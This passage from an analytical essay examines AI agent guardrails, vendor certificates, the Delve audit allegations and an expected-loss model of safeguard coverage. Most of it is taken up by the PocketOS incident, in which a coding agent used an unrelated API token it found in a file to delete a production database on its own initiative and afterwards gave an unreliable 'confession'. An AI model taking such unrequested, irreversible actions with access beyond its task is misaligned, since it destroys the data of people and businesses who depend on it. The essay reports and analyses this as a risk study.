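Other entries in the same assessment are less convincing. One covers the risk that some agents already existed in older workspaces without proper access limits or logging. NHS England called this risk "currently live" and said it couldn't be mitigated until adequate controls were in place, yet rated the remaining risk low. Someone who read only the ratings would think the problem had been solved.

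The GOV.UK Chat team looked for failures before choosing a safeguard, whereas a buyer who starts with a vendor's brochure does the reverse. The team attacked its own chatbot and found problems that it didn't believe better instructions could fix. *Output guardrails* (2024) records that the team then decided to add a check on the chatbot's answers, already knowing which failures the check was for.

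### What incomplete coverage costs

A simple formula shows what a buyer needs to know before relying on a safeguard:

yearly expected loss = H × (1 − c × e) × D

H is the number of harmful actions the agent attempts in a year, from its own mistakes or an attacker's instructions. D is the loss from each one that succeeds. Coverage is c, and e is the block rate for harmful actions on the covered routes, so 1 − c × e is the share that gets through.

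At a hypothetical company, an AI agent attempts two harmful actions a year, each of which would cost $500,000. The agent's access to critical systems saves the company $100,000 a year, and the vendor advertises a 99% block rate.

| Coverage (c) | Block rate (e) | Expected yearly loss | Benefit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | None | $1,000,000 | −$900,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | $10,000 | +$90,000 |
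| 0.91 | 0.99 | $99,100 | +$900 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | $406,000 | −$306,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 | $400,000 | −$300,000 |
| 1 | 0.89 | $110,000 | −$10,000 |

With full coverage, the access is clearly worthwhile. With coverage of 0.6, the expected loss is about forty times higher and far exceeds the benefit, even though the advertised block rate is accurate. The company needs coverage of about 0.91 to break even. At coverage of 0.6, raising the block rate from 99% to 100% saves only $6,000 a year, while raising coverage to 0.7 saves $99,000. The last row uses the 89% block rate that Anthropic measured for its classifier on dangerous commands. At that rate, the invented company would lose money even with full coverage.

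The safeguard in the fourth row prevents $594,000 of expected losses a year, but the company would still have done better to refuse the access and forgo the $100,000 benefit. A safeguard can therefore reduce the danger of every agent that has it and still leave a company worse off, if the company grants access that it would have refused without the safeguard.

Buyers can find a guardrail's block rate in the brochure, or at least a number that looks like it. They won't find the share of harmful actions that the guardrail will check, because that depends on which systems they connect to the agent. Anyone who reasons from "blocks 99% of harmful actions" to "1% risk" has assumed that the guardrail checks all of them. Some product descriptions encourage this assumption. An industry analyst named Hinchcliffe told VentureBeat that Salesforce puts "every transaction, without exception" through its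 trust layer. That may be an advantage over competitors, since only about half of the agent platforms that Hinchcliffe's firm evaluated checked every transaction as it happened. But a check on every transaction inside Salesforce doesn't cover what an agent does through a credential for another system. A check can also miss harm that it isn't built to recognize. A filter for abusive language, for example, will pass a polite message promising a refund that the company doesn't owe.

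Other advertised numbers measure neither variable. Gradient Labs' *Digital banking case study* lists "9m guardrails run" among the results of an agent that handles customer conversations for a large European bank. Those checks could have covered every dangerous action or only a few kinds. As Koch points out, even proving that a guardrail ran doesn't prove safety.

The formula also shows why a careful, honest manager may push for access that harms the company. Suppose the manager's department keeps the whole $100,000 benefit but pays only a tenth of any loss. At coverage of 0.6, the department's expected cost is $40,600, so it has an expected gain of $59,400, while the company as a whole has an expected loss of $306,000.

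A narrower credential can make up for poor coverage. If it lets the agent damage only one region's records, and D falls to $50,000, the expected loss for the entire company at coverage of 0.6 is $40,600, and the access is worth having. The sales manager's shortcut is expensive partly because the guardrail claim removes the pressure to narrow the credential.

The formula simplifies real deployments. Nobody knows H in advance, and broader access may increase it by giving the agent more ways to go wrong. Coverage has to reflect where harmful actions occur. If nine of an agent's ten tools have a check but most mistakes happen in the tenth, the true figure is far below 0.9, and an attacker will look for the unchecked tool. The expected loss is also an average. In practice, $406,000 a year means some years with no loss and others with a loss of $500,000 or more, which a small firm might not survive.

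### The case for relying on vendors

Buyers still have good reasons to rely on vendors. No buyer can test everything, and OpenAI acknowledges that parts of the infrastructure behind an agent may be opaque to the company using it. A vendor knows its own product, can afford specialists, and sees attacks on many customers. Microsoft's template describes engineers who have no standing access to customer data and get temporary, minimal permissions when they need them. A town council couldn't build such a system and would struggle to inspect one. Vendors also have reputations to protect, and a public failure could cost a large vendor far more in lost sales than it cost the affected customer. Companies already hand their payroll, email and data storage to outsiders for similar reasons.

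Refusing access also has drawbacks. While a security team runs its tests, callers still wait 24 minutes. Salesforce describes a 16-year-old who used the police forces' live chat to quietly report a threatening argument between his parents, which let operators send officers without a phone call. Requiring every safeguard to pass a full independent test before anything could be connected would have delayed that service too. It is still reasonable to make safeguards a condition of access. C# Corner's *Salesforce Deepens Partnership with Anthropic to Bring Claude AI to Regulated Industries* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that regulated industries "need safeguards before they can deploy in sensitive systems". That is true, as long as buyers don't take it to mean that having safeguards is enough.

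These arguments support trusting a vendor's claims about its block rate and about whatever runs on its own machines, but not its claims about coverage. A payroll company performs the whole calculation itself, so it can test what it promises. An agent's vendor makes promises about actions in the buyer's databases and payment systems, which it has never seen, so its expertise is little help in judging whether the sales manager's credential also gives access to the billing records.

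Combinations of tools make this even harder. Sure notes that each part of an agent's setup may be valid in isolation, with the risk appearing only in combination. OpenAI gives the example of one tool that reads sensitive data and another that sends messages outside the company. Either might pass a review alone, but together they could leak the data. Each tool's vendor could test it thoroughly and still miss the problem, because only the buyer knows that the same agent has both.

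Reputation is also a weaker safeguard here. A vendor's reputation suffers when its classifier misses an attack the vendor advertised it could stop. But when the harm comes through a tool the classifier never checked, the vendor can truthfully reply that its product worked as described and that the customer chose to connect the tool.

Vendors leave this part of the work to the customer, and OpenAI does so even when a provider operates the agent. The buyer has to list the most damaging actions the credential allows and find out whether any check applies to each one. This is less work than testing everything, and it doesn't require re-measuring the classifier's block rate. Certificates and security questionnaires can help a buyer judge the vendor, but they can't supply the list of damaging actions.

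The list also goes out of date. When Dodds credited the guardrails in December 2025, Bobbi answered questions using about 90 approved articles. Salesforce has since described the platform behind it as integrated with older police systems, including NicheRMS, the forces' main system for crime and case records. That doesn't mean Bobbi can open a case file. But if the forces ever let it, the earlier assurance about "every automated interaction" will date from when the worst Bobbi could do was give a bad answer or fail to notice that someone needed help.

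## How questionnaires and certificates stand in for testing

Large organizations usually put a purchased agent through a security review before they connect it. A thorough review would produce the list of damaging actions that the vendor can't supply. The details vary, and small companies may skip several steps, but a typical review of the sales manager's record-correcting agent would go roughly like this:

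| Step | What happens | Does it examine the buyer's own deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The sales manager fills in a form naming the product, its purpose, and the data and systems it needs | Only as the manager describes it |
| Vendor questionnaire | The vendor answers standard questions about encryption, staff access, past breaches and perhaps AI safeguards | No |
| Certificates | The reviewer collects the vendor's audit reports and certificates | No |
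| Data-flow review | The reviewer traces where customer records go, including to the company that runs the language model | Yes, but only the movement of data |
| Permission design | An engineer decides what the agent's credential can read, change and delete | Yes |
| Test | Someone uses that credential to attempt harmful actions on a copy of the database | Yes |
| Sign-off | A named manager accepts the remaining risk | No, the manager relies on the earlier steps |

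The questionnaire and certificates require the least work from the buyer because the vendor usually has them ready. A team short of time can complete every step about the vendor, rush the steps about its own systems, and still have a thick file to show the manager who signs off.

A questionnaire collects more of the vendor's claims about its safeguards. A vendor whose only guardrail is a written instruction can truthfully answer that its product has guardrails. The answer may also have been written by nobody at the vendor. Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain security certificates, sells software that fills in questionnaires. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, defended the product by pointing out that even its critics acknowledged it had automated 70% of one questionnaire. In *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*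 (2026), the security advisory firm IANS tells companies to pick five to ten of the controls they describe to customers at random and check that current evidence for them exists. This check would be unnecessary if questionnaire answers were reliably true.

### What the certificates cover

In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Chio (2026) calls the SOC 2 report the "de facto signal of trust" in business software. Chio runs a company that assesses vendors, so he has an interest in buyers wanting more than a report, but few people in the trade would dispute that description. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on whether a vendor's controls meet criteria set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The controls include who can log in to the vendor's systems, how it approves changes to its software, and how it responds to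 a breach. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

The vendor has considerable say over what an assessment covers. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) can apply to an entire company, one division or a single function. Of the five categories in the title, only security is required. A vendor can therefore leave out processing integrity, the category most closely related to an agent's mistakes, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorized.

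A SOC 2 report also depends on controls that other organizations run. According to the report on ANS (2025), a British cloud services company that hosts on Microsoft Azure, ANS can meet its commitments only if Microsoft's controls also work. The report doesn't disclose those controls, and it refers to others that ANS's customers have to run themselves. For an agent vendor, the outside supplier may be the developer of the language model, and the customer's controls are likely to include limiting the agent's credential. In that case, a buyer who files the report and skips permission design has left out a control that the auditor assumed the buyer would run.

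ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI inside an organization. To earn a certificate, a company must show an outside certification body that it has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and effects, and corrects problems it finds. A certificate is useful evidence that someone at the vendor is in charge of the agent's safety. But the standard does not limit how often an agent may take a harmful action, so two certified companies could sell agents with very different failure rates.

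AIUC-1, a newer standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers agents themselves. It combines an audit with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. The British standards company BSI audits the organization's governance, policies and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. *AIUC-1 Pre-Certification*, a page promoting a testing tool, lists requirements to restrict unsafe tool calls and have a third party test them, with outside testing every quarter. These requirements address the risk of an agent deleting a database more directly than anything required by SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001.

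AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. The vendor also picks the auditor from firms AIUC has accredited on its own authority. Fin, which sells a customer service agent, tells buyers in its *AIUC-1 Certification* that the standard offers a structured way to assess whether an agent's risks have been tested and managed. That claim is fair for the setup the testers saw, but not for a billing system that only the buyer connects.

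### Four shortcuts

Reviewers can mistake a certificate about a company for evidence about its agent, and sometimes they don't read the certificate closely. In Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, an auditor describes a client who said its software supplier had a SOC 2. When they opened the document together, they found that the supplier had written it itself. It contained a description of the system, a list of controls and management's statement that the controls were met, but no opinion from an accounting firm. Even a genuine report wouldn't have shown how an agent behaves. Suppose the sales manager's agent overwrites 10,000 correct phone numbers using a valid credential. The vendor's next SOC 2 report could still list no problems, because its login checks, backups and breach procedures could all have worked perfectly.

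Approval of a product can also extend to agent features that the vendor adds later. A retailer might review a helpdesk program in 2024, when it only stores and sorts customers' messages. If the vendor adds an agent two years later that can answer customers and issue refunds, an administrator might switch it on without filling in an intake form, because the program is already on the approved list. An agent that was itself reviewed can also change afterward. Cursor began to present Auto-review as its default in June 2026, so a reviewer who had studied the default settings in May would have approved something different from what new users got in July. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found in a survey that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about. Some of these could be features switched on inside approved products, though others are probably agents that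 employees connected themselves.

Companies may evaluate an agent's permissions only once. In a hypothetical case published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, a company evaluated its purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Over time, other agents came to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions without checking them. By the time an attacker took over a minor tool and inherited the agent's permissions, a false approval could spread further than it could have at deployment. The original review might have described the risk correctly when it was done but been out of date by the time of the attack.

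Software can repeat this mistake over a much shorter period. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company has an agent that sorts support requests and looks up customers' accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at startup. The agent then keeps reusing those stored permission decisions. An attacker who takes over the component can reach account functions that should need a fresh check for every request, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A reviewer who asked whether the system checks permissions would get a truthful yes, and would find the flaw only by asking when it checks them. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey gave little sign that companies would catch an agent going too far. Only 11% of respondents said their organization automatically blocks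 an agent that exceeds its scope, while 38% said it requires a person's approval and 24% said it requires a log entry.

Finally, managers can treat a pilot's clean record as proof that wider access is safe. In a hypothetical case, an agent handles 600 refund requests during a trial without making a bad payment, and the company then lets it handle 60,000 a year. As with a vendor's perfect score on a small test, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5% (at the 95% confidence level), or 300 bad payments a year. That estimate assumes later requests resemble those in the pilot. If a clerk approved every refund during the pilot, the record reflects the clerk's checks as well as the agent's decisions. If the trial credential could only read records, the agent couldn't have deleted anything, so the pilot provides no evidence about deletion.

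Longer pilots help with the first problem but not with the others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that existing security evaluations only partly reflect real conditions. A small change in wording can alter the result. A pilot is good evidence for continuing the same access on the same kind of work, but that evidence weakens with each new tool or permission.

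### How many agents get full approval

Some agents go live with little or no review. The figure most often used to show this comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs. Its *State of AI Agent Security 2026* report draws on a survey of 919 people in leadership and technical roles, according to Shadow AI Watch, a website about unapproved AI use. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) gives the result as "Only 14.4% have full security/IT approval for agents going live".

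That wording has at least two meanings. It could mean that 14.4% of agents get full approval, which is how people often repeat it, or that 14.4% of organizations approve all their agents. A company that had approved 99 of its 100 agents would count as a near-total success on the first reading and a failure on the second. "Full approval" is also vague. A security team that collected a SOC 2 report and signed the form might well say it had given full approval.

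Gravitee also has a commercial interest in the research, which it cited when it launched a product for controlling agents. It wrote in the announcement that nearly half of companies' agents run without active monitoring or security. Intelligibberish's account is that 47.1% of agents receive monitoring, which would leave more than half without it. The two numbers may come from different questions, but the difference is a reason not to rely on either. The survey's best-known result, in a Gravitee statement carried by CIO Dive (2026), is that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year. That figure would include suspicions that proved unfounded. Telecommunications and financial services supplied about 44% of the participants, so the sample isn't a cross-section of business.

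The survey is decent evidence that agents often go live without full approval, though it is poor evidence for any exact share. In the same survey, 82% of executives were confident that their existing policies protected them against unauthorized agent actions. They may have had good policies that their staff didn't follow, or they may have been relying on the kinds of certificates and questionnaires described above. Gravitee's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

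### When certified means worse

A certificate can be a poor guide even when it is genuine and the buyer understands its scope. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy, the best known of which came from an organization called TRUSTe. Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most visited websites. He judged which sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software signed up at each site with a different email address and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

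| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

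The explanation he gives is adverse selection, meaning that a certificate attracts the wrong applicants. A seal raises a sensible visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

or in words, if good sites hold the seal more often than bad ones. In Edelman's data it was the other way round: 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants reported about themselves, so a bad site could get the seal easily, and it had the most to gain from looking respectable. TRUSTe also earned its fees from the sites it certified. Of 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003, it concluded that none required a member to change anything.

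TRUSTe's well-behaved founding members may have given its seal a good reputation that kept it valuable to later applicants. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998, but 3.4% among its 1,554 members in January 2006. This trend is less certain than the main comparison because he had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did at the time of the study.

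TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a site can improve its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails a week. The seal failed a test it wasn't designed for, though, because SiteAdvisor measured spam and unwanted software while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. Edelman argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct anyway. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

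The Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine seal required a more detailed evaluation, and its holders did better than average. With only three bad sites among 287, the advantage wasn't statistically significant. Among more complex sites, holders were estimated to do worse, but that difference wasn't significant either. The evaluation process was also slow. The organization had issued only 631 seals and later closed the program to new applicants.

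The mechanism applies to agent certificates better than the numbers do. Vendors pay their SOC 2 and AIUC-1 auditors and have a say in the scope, and a vendor with a weak product has a strong reason to want a certificate. But SOC 2 auditors are supposed to test evidence, which TRUSTe usually didn't do. Many large customers also won't buy without a SOC 2 report, so careful and careless vendors alike have to get one. When nearly all vendors of both kinds have the report, a buyer learns very little from it, and it no longer suggests a worse vendor. AIUC-1 is more like the early trust seals because it is voluntary and new, although its testing should make it harder to get. Nobody appears to have compared incident rates for certified and uncertified agents, so there is no way yet to know whether AIUC-1 will follow the pattern of SOC 2 or of the early seals.

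### The Delve allegations

The case for SOC 2 over a trust seal depends on the auditor doing the tests. Sherry reported in *The Delve Scandal*, for *Inc.* magazine, that Delve had promised to get companies through certification in days instead of weeks or months, and that investors had valued it at $300 million. In March 2026 a former Delve client, writing in *Delve* under the pseudonym DeepDelver, alleged that auditors hadn't done the tests for hundreds of companies. DeepDelver accused Delve of fabricating evidence of board meetings and tests, and of sending clients to audit firms that approved whatever they received.

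The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet linking to clients' audit reports. According to IANS, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports stated the auditor's conclusions in identical words, including a sentence with a word missing. DeepDelver also alleged that some of those conclusions existed before the observation period ended.

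Delve denied the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company doesn't issue audit reports, that licensed independent auditors test the controls and sign the opinions, and that similar wording is normal because everyone works from the same standards. It described the pre-filled documents as templates for clients to edit. Kaushik later apologized to customers for falling short of the company's standards, offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from Delve's network, and stopped all automation that touched audit work. He also said the accuser was an attacker who had bought the product under false pretenses and stolen data. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had quietly dropped Delve from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways".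 On May 21, Chio wrote that the allegations remained unproven.

Identical text is weaker evidence of skipped testing than it looks, because auditors' opinions follow a set form and a shared typo proves only copying. Delve's own description of its process is more troubling, because it says the client receives a draft report before the auditors do their independent testing. An honest auditor could still overturn the draft, but one in a hurry might not.

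Some of the clients Sherry names sell AI agents. 11x, which makes an automated sales representative, said it would change providers. Bland, which builds agents for phone calls, said it was hiring an independent auditor to confirm its controls were sound. Wispr Flow, another client, ran an internal audit and found gaps "between policy and implementation". A customer that had accepted any of these companies' reports would have good reason to ask for a new one. But even a flawless new audit of Bland would cover only how the company runs its systems, so the customer would still have to find out what the agent might promise a caller.

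## Incidents with production credentials

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, then published an account naming the safety claims he had relied on. Readers can therefore compare what a customer thought each safeguard covered with what it did cover, which is rare.

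### The deletion

Crane's company, PocketOS, was using Cursor's agent with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system where mistakes aren't supposed to reach customers. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, keeps a database. In a file unrelated to the task, the agent found an API token, which lets a program send commands to Railway. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system accepted it when the agent used it in a terminal command to delete the volume. The deletion took nine seconds and removed PocketOS's production data.

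The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system went on billing firms that had signed up recently, although they were missing from the restored database.

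More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Sunday, it restored everything within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway used a second set of backups, its "disaster backups," which it keeps off site for events such as hardware failures. Crane evidently hadn't known that he could count on them, and his customers had already lost a weekend.

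### Safeguards around the agent

Crane had two sets of written rules in place, his own in the project's configuration and the instructions that Cursor gives the model. Both were advisory. The agent later quoted two rules. One was a profane order never to guess, which the agent broke by deleting a volume without establishing what was on it, whatever led to the deletion. The other forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The deletion didn't involve Git, a program that tracks versions of code. A careful employee would have understood that the rule also ruled out erasing a database, but read literally it didn't apply, so it was arguably too narrow.

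Cursor's approval prompt could more plausibly have stopped the deletion. Six months earlier, Cursor had described its "primary protection" as guardrails around what an agent can do, including manual approval for sensitive actions. By default, any terminal command needed approval. The agent used a terminal command, so it would have needed approval if the prompt was switched on.

Crane doesn't give the approval settings, and nobody else has made them public. They matter more than any other missing fact in the case. There are three main explanations for how the command ran. PocketOS may have turned approval off or pre-approved the program that sends web requests, which would mean the customer had removed the safeguard. Someone may have clicked to approve the command, which would mean the human check was in place but failed. Or Cursor's software may have failed to ask for approval when it should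 have, which would be the vendor's fault. Crane writes that the agent acted entirely on its own initiative, which makes a knowing approval unlikely. Someone may still have approved the command absent-mindedly, since Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt they see.

An attentive person might also have approved the command. It included the operation's name, volumeDelete, but identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and nothing in it showed that the volume belonged to production. A programmer who knew the agent was working in staging could reasonably have assumed that it was deleting a test disk.

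PocketOS kept a powerful token where the agent could read it, and Cursor let agents read files without approval unless the customer had listed them as off limits. The approval prompt was therefore never meant to catch the step that turned a staging task into a threat to production. Customers had to guard against this themselves. Cursor recommends using the operating system's file permissions to protect secrets and, for stronger isolation, running the agent on a dedicated machine with limited access to production systems.

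Cursor also stated in 2025 that default settings prevented an agent from making arbitrary network requests. The deletion was such a request. A terminal command can contact almost any address, but by default Cursor held each command for approval, so the statement may have been accurate. If so, the approval prompt was the only protection it described. A customer who switched off the prompt to save time might not have realized that doing so also removed the restriction on network requests.

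The "Destructive Guardrails" that Crane quoted were probably Cursor's hooks, and he doesn't mention installing one. A hook that looked for Railway's web address or the word volumeDelete could have stopped the deletion. Cursor publishes sample hooks, including one that blocks git commands and another that hides files containing GitHub keys, but neither would have detected Railway's token or its deletion command.

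Plan Mode is the most doubtful item on Crane's list. He cites Cursor's marketing of it and an earlier failure, but doesn't say that it was on in this case. A Railway customer, document8n, wrote in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that the agent had been in plan mode. That account was secondhand, and it wrongly said that the agent had used Railway's command-line program, when it had sent a web request. Plan Mode is relevant to the case only if it was on, which would mean that Cursor's promise of a read-only agent failed badly.

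Finally, Crane had relied on the quality of the model. He stresses that PocketOS paid for what he considered the best one on sale, because he expects the reply that he should have bought a better one. A more capable model may well make fewer mistakes of this kind, but its quality was not a separate safeguard, because the rules only worked if the model followed them.

### What the "confession" is worth

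Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and it listed the rules it had broken. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked anything, and had acted without being asked. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record", and news outlets reported it as a confession.

When a language model is asked to explain its actions, it generates a likely continuation of the text in front of it and doesn't consult a record of its reasons. By then, that text included the rules, the command and an angry customer's request for an explanation. As The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, points out, the agent could list the rules because they were in that text, and the right questions would get the same model to confess to killing President Kennedy. The customer would have expected an apology, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*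 reports that earlier research has found agents adjusting their answers to please the user.

The confession is still some evidence that the rules were in the agent's instructions, especially as Crane says the wording matches Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own. It can't establish why the agent deleted the volume. The agent may have mistaken a production disk for a staging one, as it wrote, or this may be the most natural story to tell afterward. *The Verge's PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advised readers to treat details supplied by the chatbot with caution. The main facts don't depend on the chatbot, because Railway confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume.

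### Safeguards at Railway

Once the agent had sent its command, only Railway's system could block it. The token could do anything in Crane's account, although it was made for managing domains and he assumed it could do nothing else. Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation four days after the deletion, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project and environment, along with a separate system for outside apps. Crane's token had the broadest scope. Abdelwahab wrote that the right scope existed, but that the process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious and the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required.

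That concession supports Crane's complaint that nothing had warned him. But the claim that the right scope existed is only half true. The Daily WTF's writer tried out Railway's tokens and found that the narrowest kind can do anything within its environment, so a token able to change production's domain settings could also delete production's data. If PocketOS needed a token to manage its live service's domains, even the narrowest one would have allowed this deletion. Crane, however, overstates the problem when he writes that tokens couldn't be limited by environment, since a token for staging alone would have kept the agent out of production. Railway had no token limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. In a forum thread where mariocodesforfun had asked whether Railway offered read-only access, another customer had wanted a read-only token for peace of mind when using AI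 agents.

Railway had advertised a safeguard against this kind of accident. Abdelwahab told customers in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that they had 48 hours to undo a deletion, and that this now covered volumes. Railway marked the volume for deletion, emailed the administrators, and destroyed it only if nobody objected in time. Anyone deleting a volume through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, also had to be an administrator and pass a second login check if the account had one.

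None of this applied to deletions requested through the API. Abdelwahab's article doesn't make this clear, although a programmer who studied the code printed in it would find a branch that deletes immediately unless the request specifies a delay. In the expected-loss formula, the undo window may have been almost perfectly effective on the route it covered, but its coverage of API deletions was zero.

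Another customer had run into this on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes using the same API command to remove a duplicate volume, picking the wrong one, and losing a production database. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions through the dashboard, and that Railway's API documentation warned of permanent deletion. The employee didn't mention disaster backups, and the thread closed without a recovery. So at least one Railway employee knew that the window didn't cover API deletions. Cooper apparently didn't have this in mind when Crane told him about the PocketOS deletion, because he answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had evals, or automated tests, for this. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own built-in agent.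 If Cooper meant those, they covered a different agent, using different tools, from the one that deleted PocketOS's data.

Backups were the last safeguard. Railway's *Backups* lists the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups," which was already there in February 2026, two months before the deletion. Crane calls it buried, but it is a plain sentence on the page that anyone setting up backups would consult. Some customers already knew of the risk, and long before the deletion tlonny asked in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* about accidentally wiping a production volume and losing its backups. Crane is still right that such backups are little help in the emergency many people want them for. They protect against a bad change to the data, such as an update that overwrites every price, but only if the volume survives.

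Crane's description wasn't quite accurate either. He wrote that the backups had been in the same volume and were lost with it. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had spread to the backup records and made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The customer still couldn't use them until someone at Railway intervened.

### Whether Crane should have known

Crane argues that companies market protection faster than they build it, and that a customer who buys the recommended product, pays for the top model and writes explicit rules has followed the vendors' advice but may still be unprotected. He concludes that the systems an agent connects to must enforce limits when they check tokens and carry out deletions, and that written instructions to the model can't be the only protection.

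The Daily WTF replies that Cursor's documents were explicit and that PocketOS hadn't read or heeded them. It compares careless users of agents to people who speed on motorcycles without helmets, who know the danger but have decided it doesn't apply to them. It argues that PocketOS was responsible for keeping the token safe and having a second set of backups. It adds that the three-month-old copy shows the company once made backups outside Railway's system but had stopped.

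The Daily WTF is largely right about backups and keys. PocketOS held other businesses' reservations, and a recent copy with a different provider would have reduced the disaster to a short disruption, whichever agent or employee had caused the loss. Railway's documentation warned that its own backups wouldn't survive the loss of a volume. Even a token believed to control only web domains can take a live service offline if misused, so it shouldn't have been stored in a readable file. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, but not PocketOS.

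The Daily WTF's argument about the guardrails is weaker. It cites Cursor's rule that every call to a connected outside tool needs approval unless the customer lists the tool as pre-approved, and concludes that PocketOS was among the people who turn such protections off. But the agent ran a terminal command instead of calling a connected tool. A separate rule covered terminal commands, and nobody has shown what PocketOS's settings were. An experienced software writer picked the wrong safeguard even with the documentation open and the incident already explained, which is some evidence that the documentation was less clear in practice than the reply suggests.

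Reading more of Railway's material wouldn't reliably have helped with deletion either. Customers would have learned from the API documentation that the command was permanent, but the article on "oops-proofing" would have led them to believe that deletions could be undone. In that article, Abdelwahab wrote that accidental deletion of production resources "isn't a skill issue" and blamed the tools, so Railway can hardly object when customers expect its tools to protect them.

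The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. The Daily WTF doubts this, because most cloud providers' APIs don't ask for confirmation and treat any request made with a valid key as intentional. Customers' automated scripts rely on that, and a script that creates and deletes test systems all night can't wait for someone to answer a text message. A delay before deletion avoids this conflict because the script can keep running and a person can still reverse a mistake the next morning.

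### Did the safety claims unlock the access?

PocketOS is often the first example people give of a company that trusted an agent's guardrails, but it is less clear that this trust was why the agent had production access. Crane did tell ABC News, "I thought we were protected." However, nobody at PocketOS decided to give the agent that access. It was working in staging and found a Railway token by itself. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. He misunderstood the token's reach because Railway had told him too little about it, not because a vendor had promised to restrain the agent.

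Cursor's claims could have influenced PocketOS's earlier decision to let an agent run commands on a machine that also held live credentials. Crane doesn't say that he would have refused this without the claims. In the same ABC interview, after he had learned how little the safeguards covered, he said he would still use AI every day and that it would be stupid not to. This suggests that the guardrails probably weren't why he adopted the agent. He also gave his account after suffering a loss and contacting lawyers, when he had strong reason to stress his reliance on the vendors' promises.

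Vendor assurances more plausibly affected how carefully PocketOS worked around the agent. A founder who believes that destructive commands will be blocked, that a domain token can only affect domains and that backups exist has less reason to search old files for keys or pay for a second backup service. This would be closer to risk compensation than to the strict licensing effect. Crane's account fits this explanation well, but one man's recollection can't prove it.

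### What Railway changed

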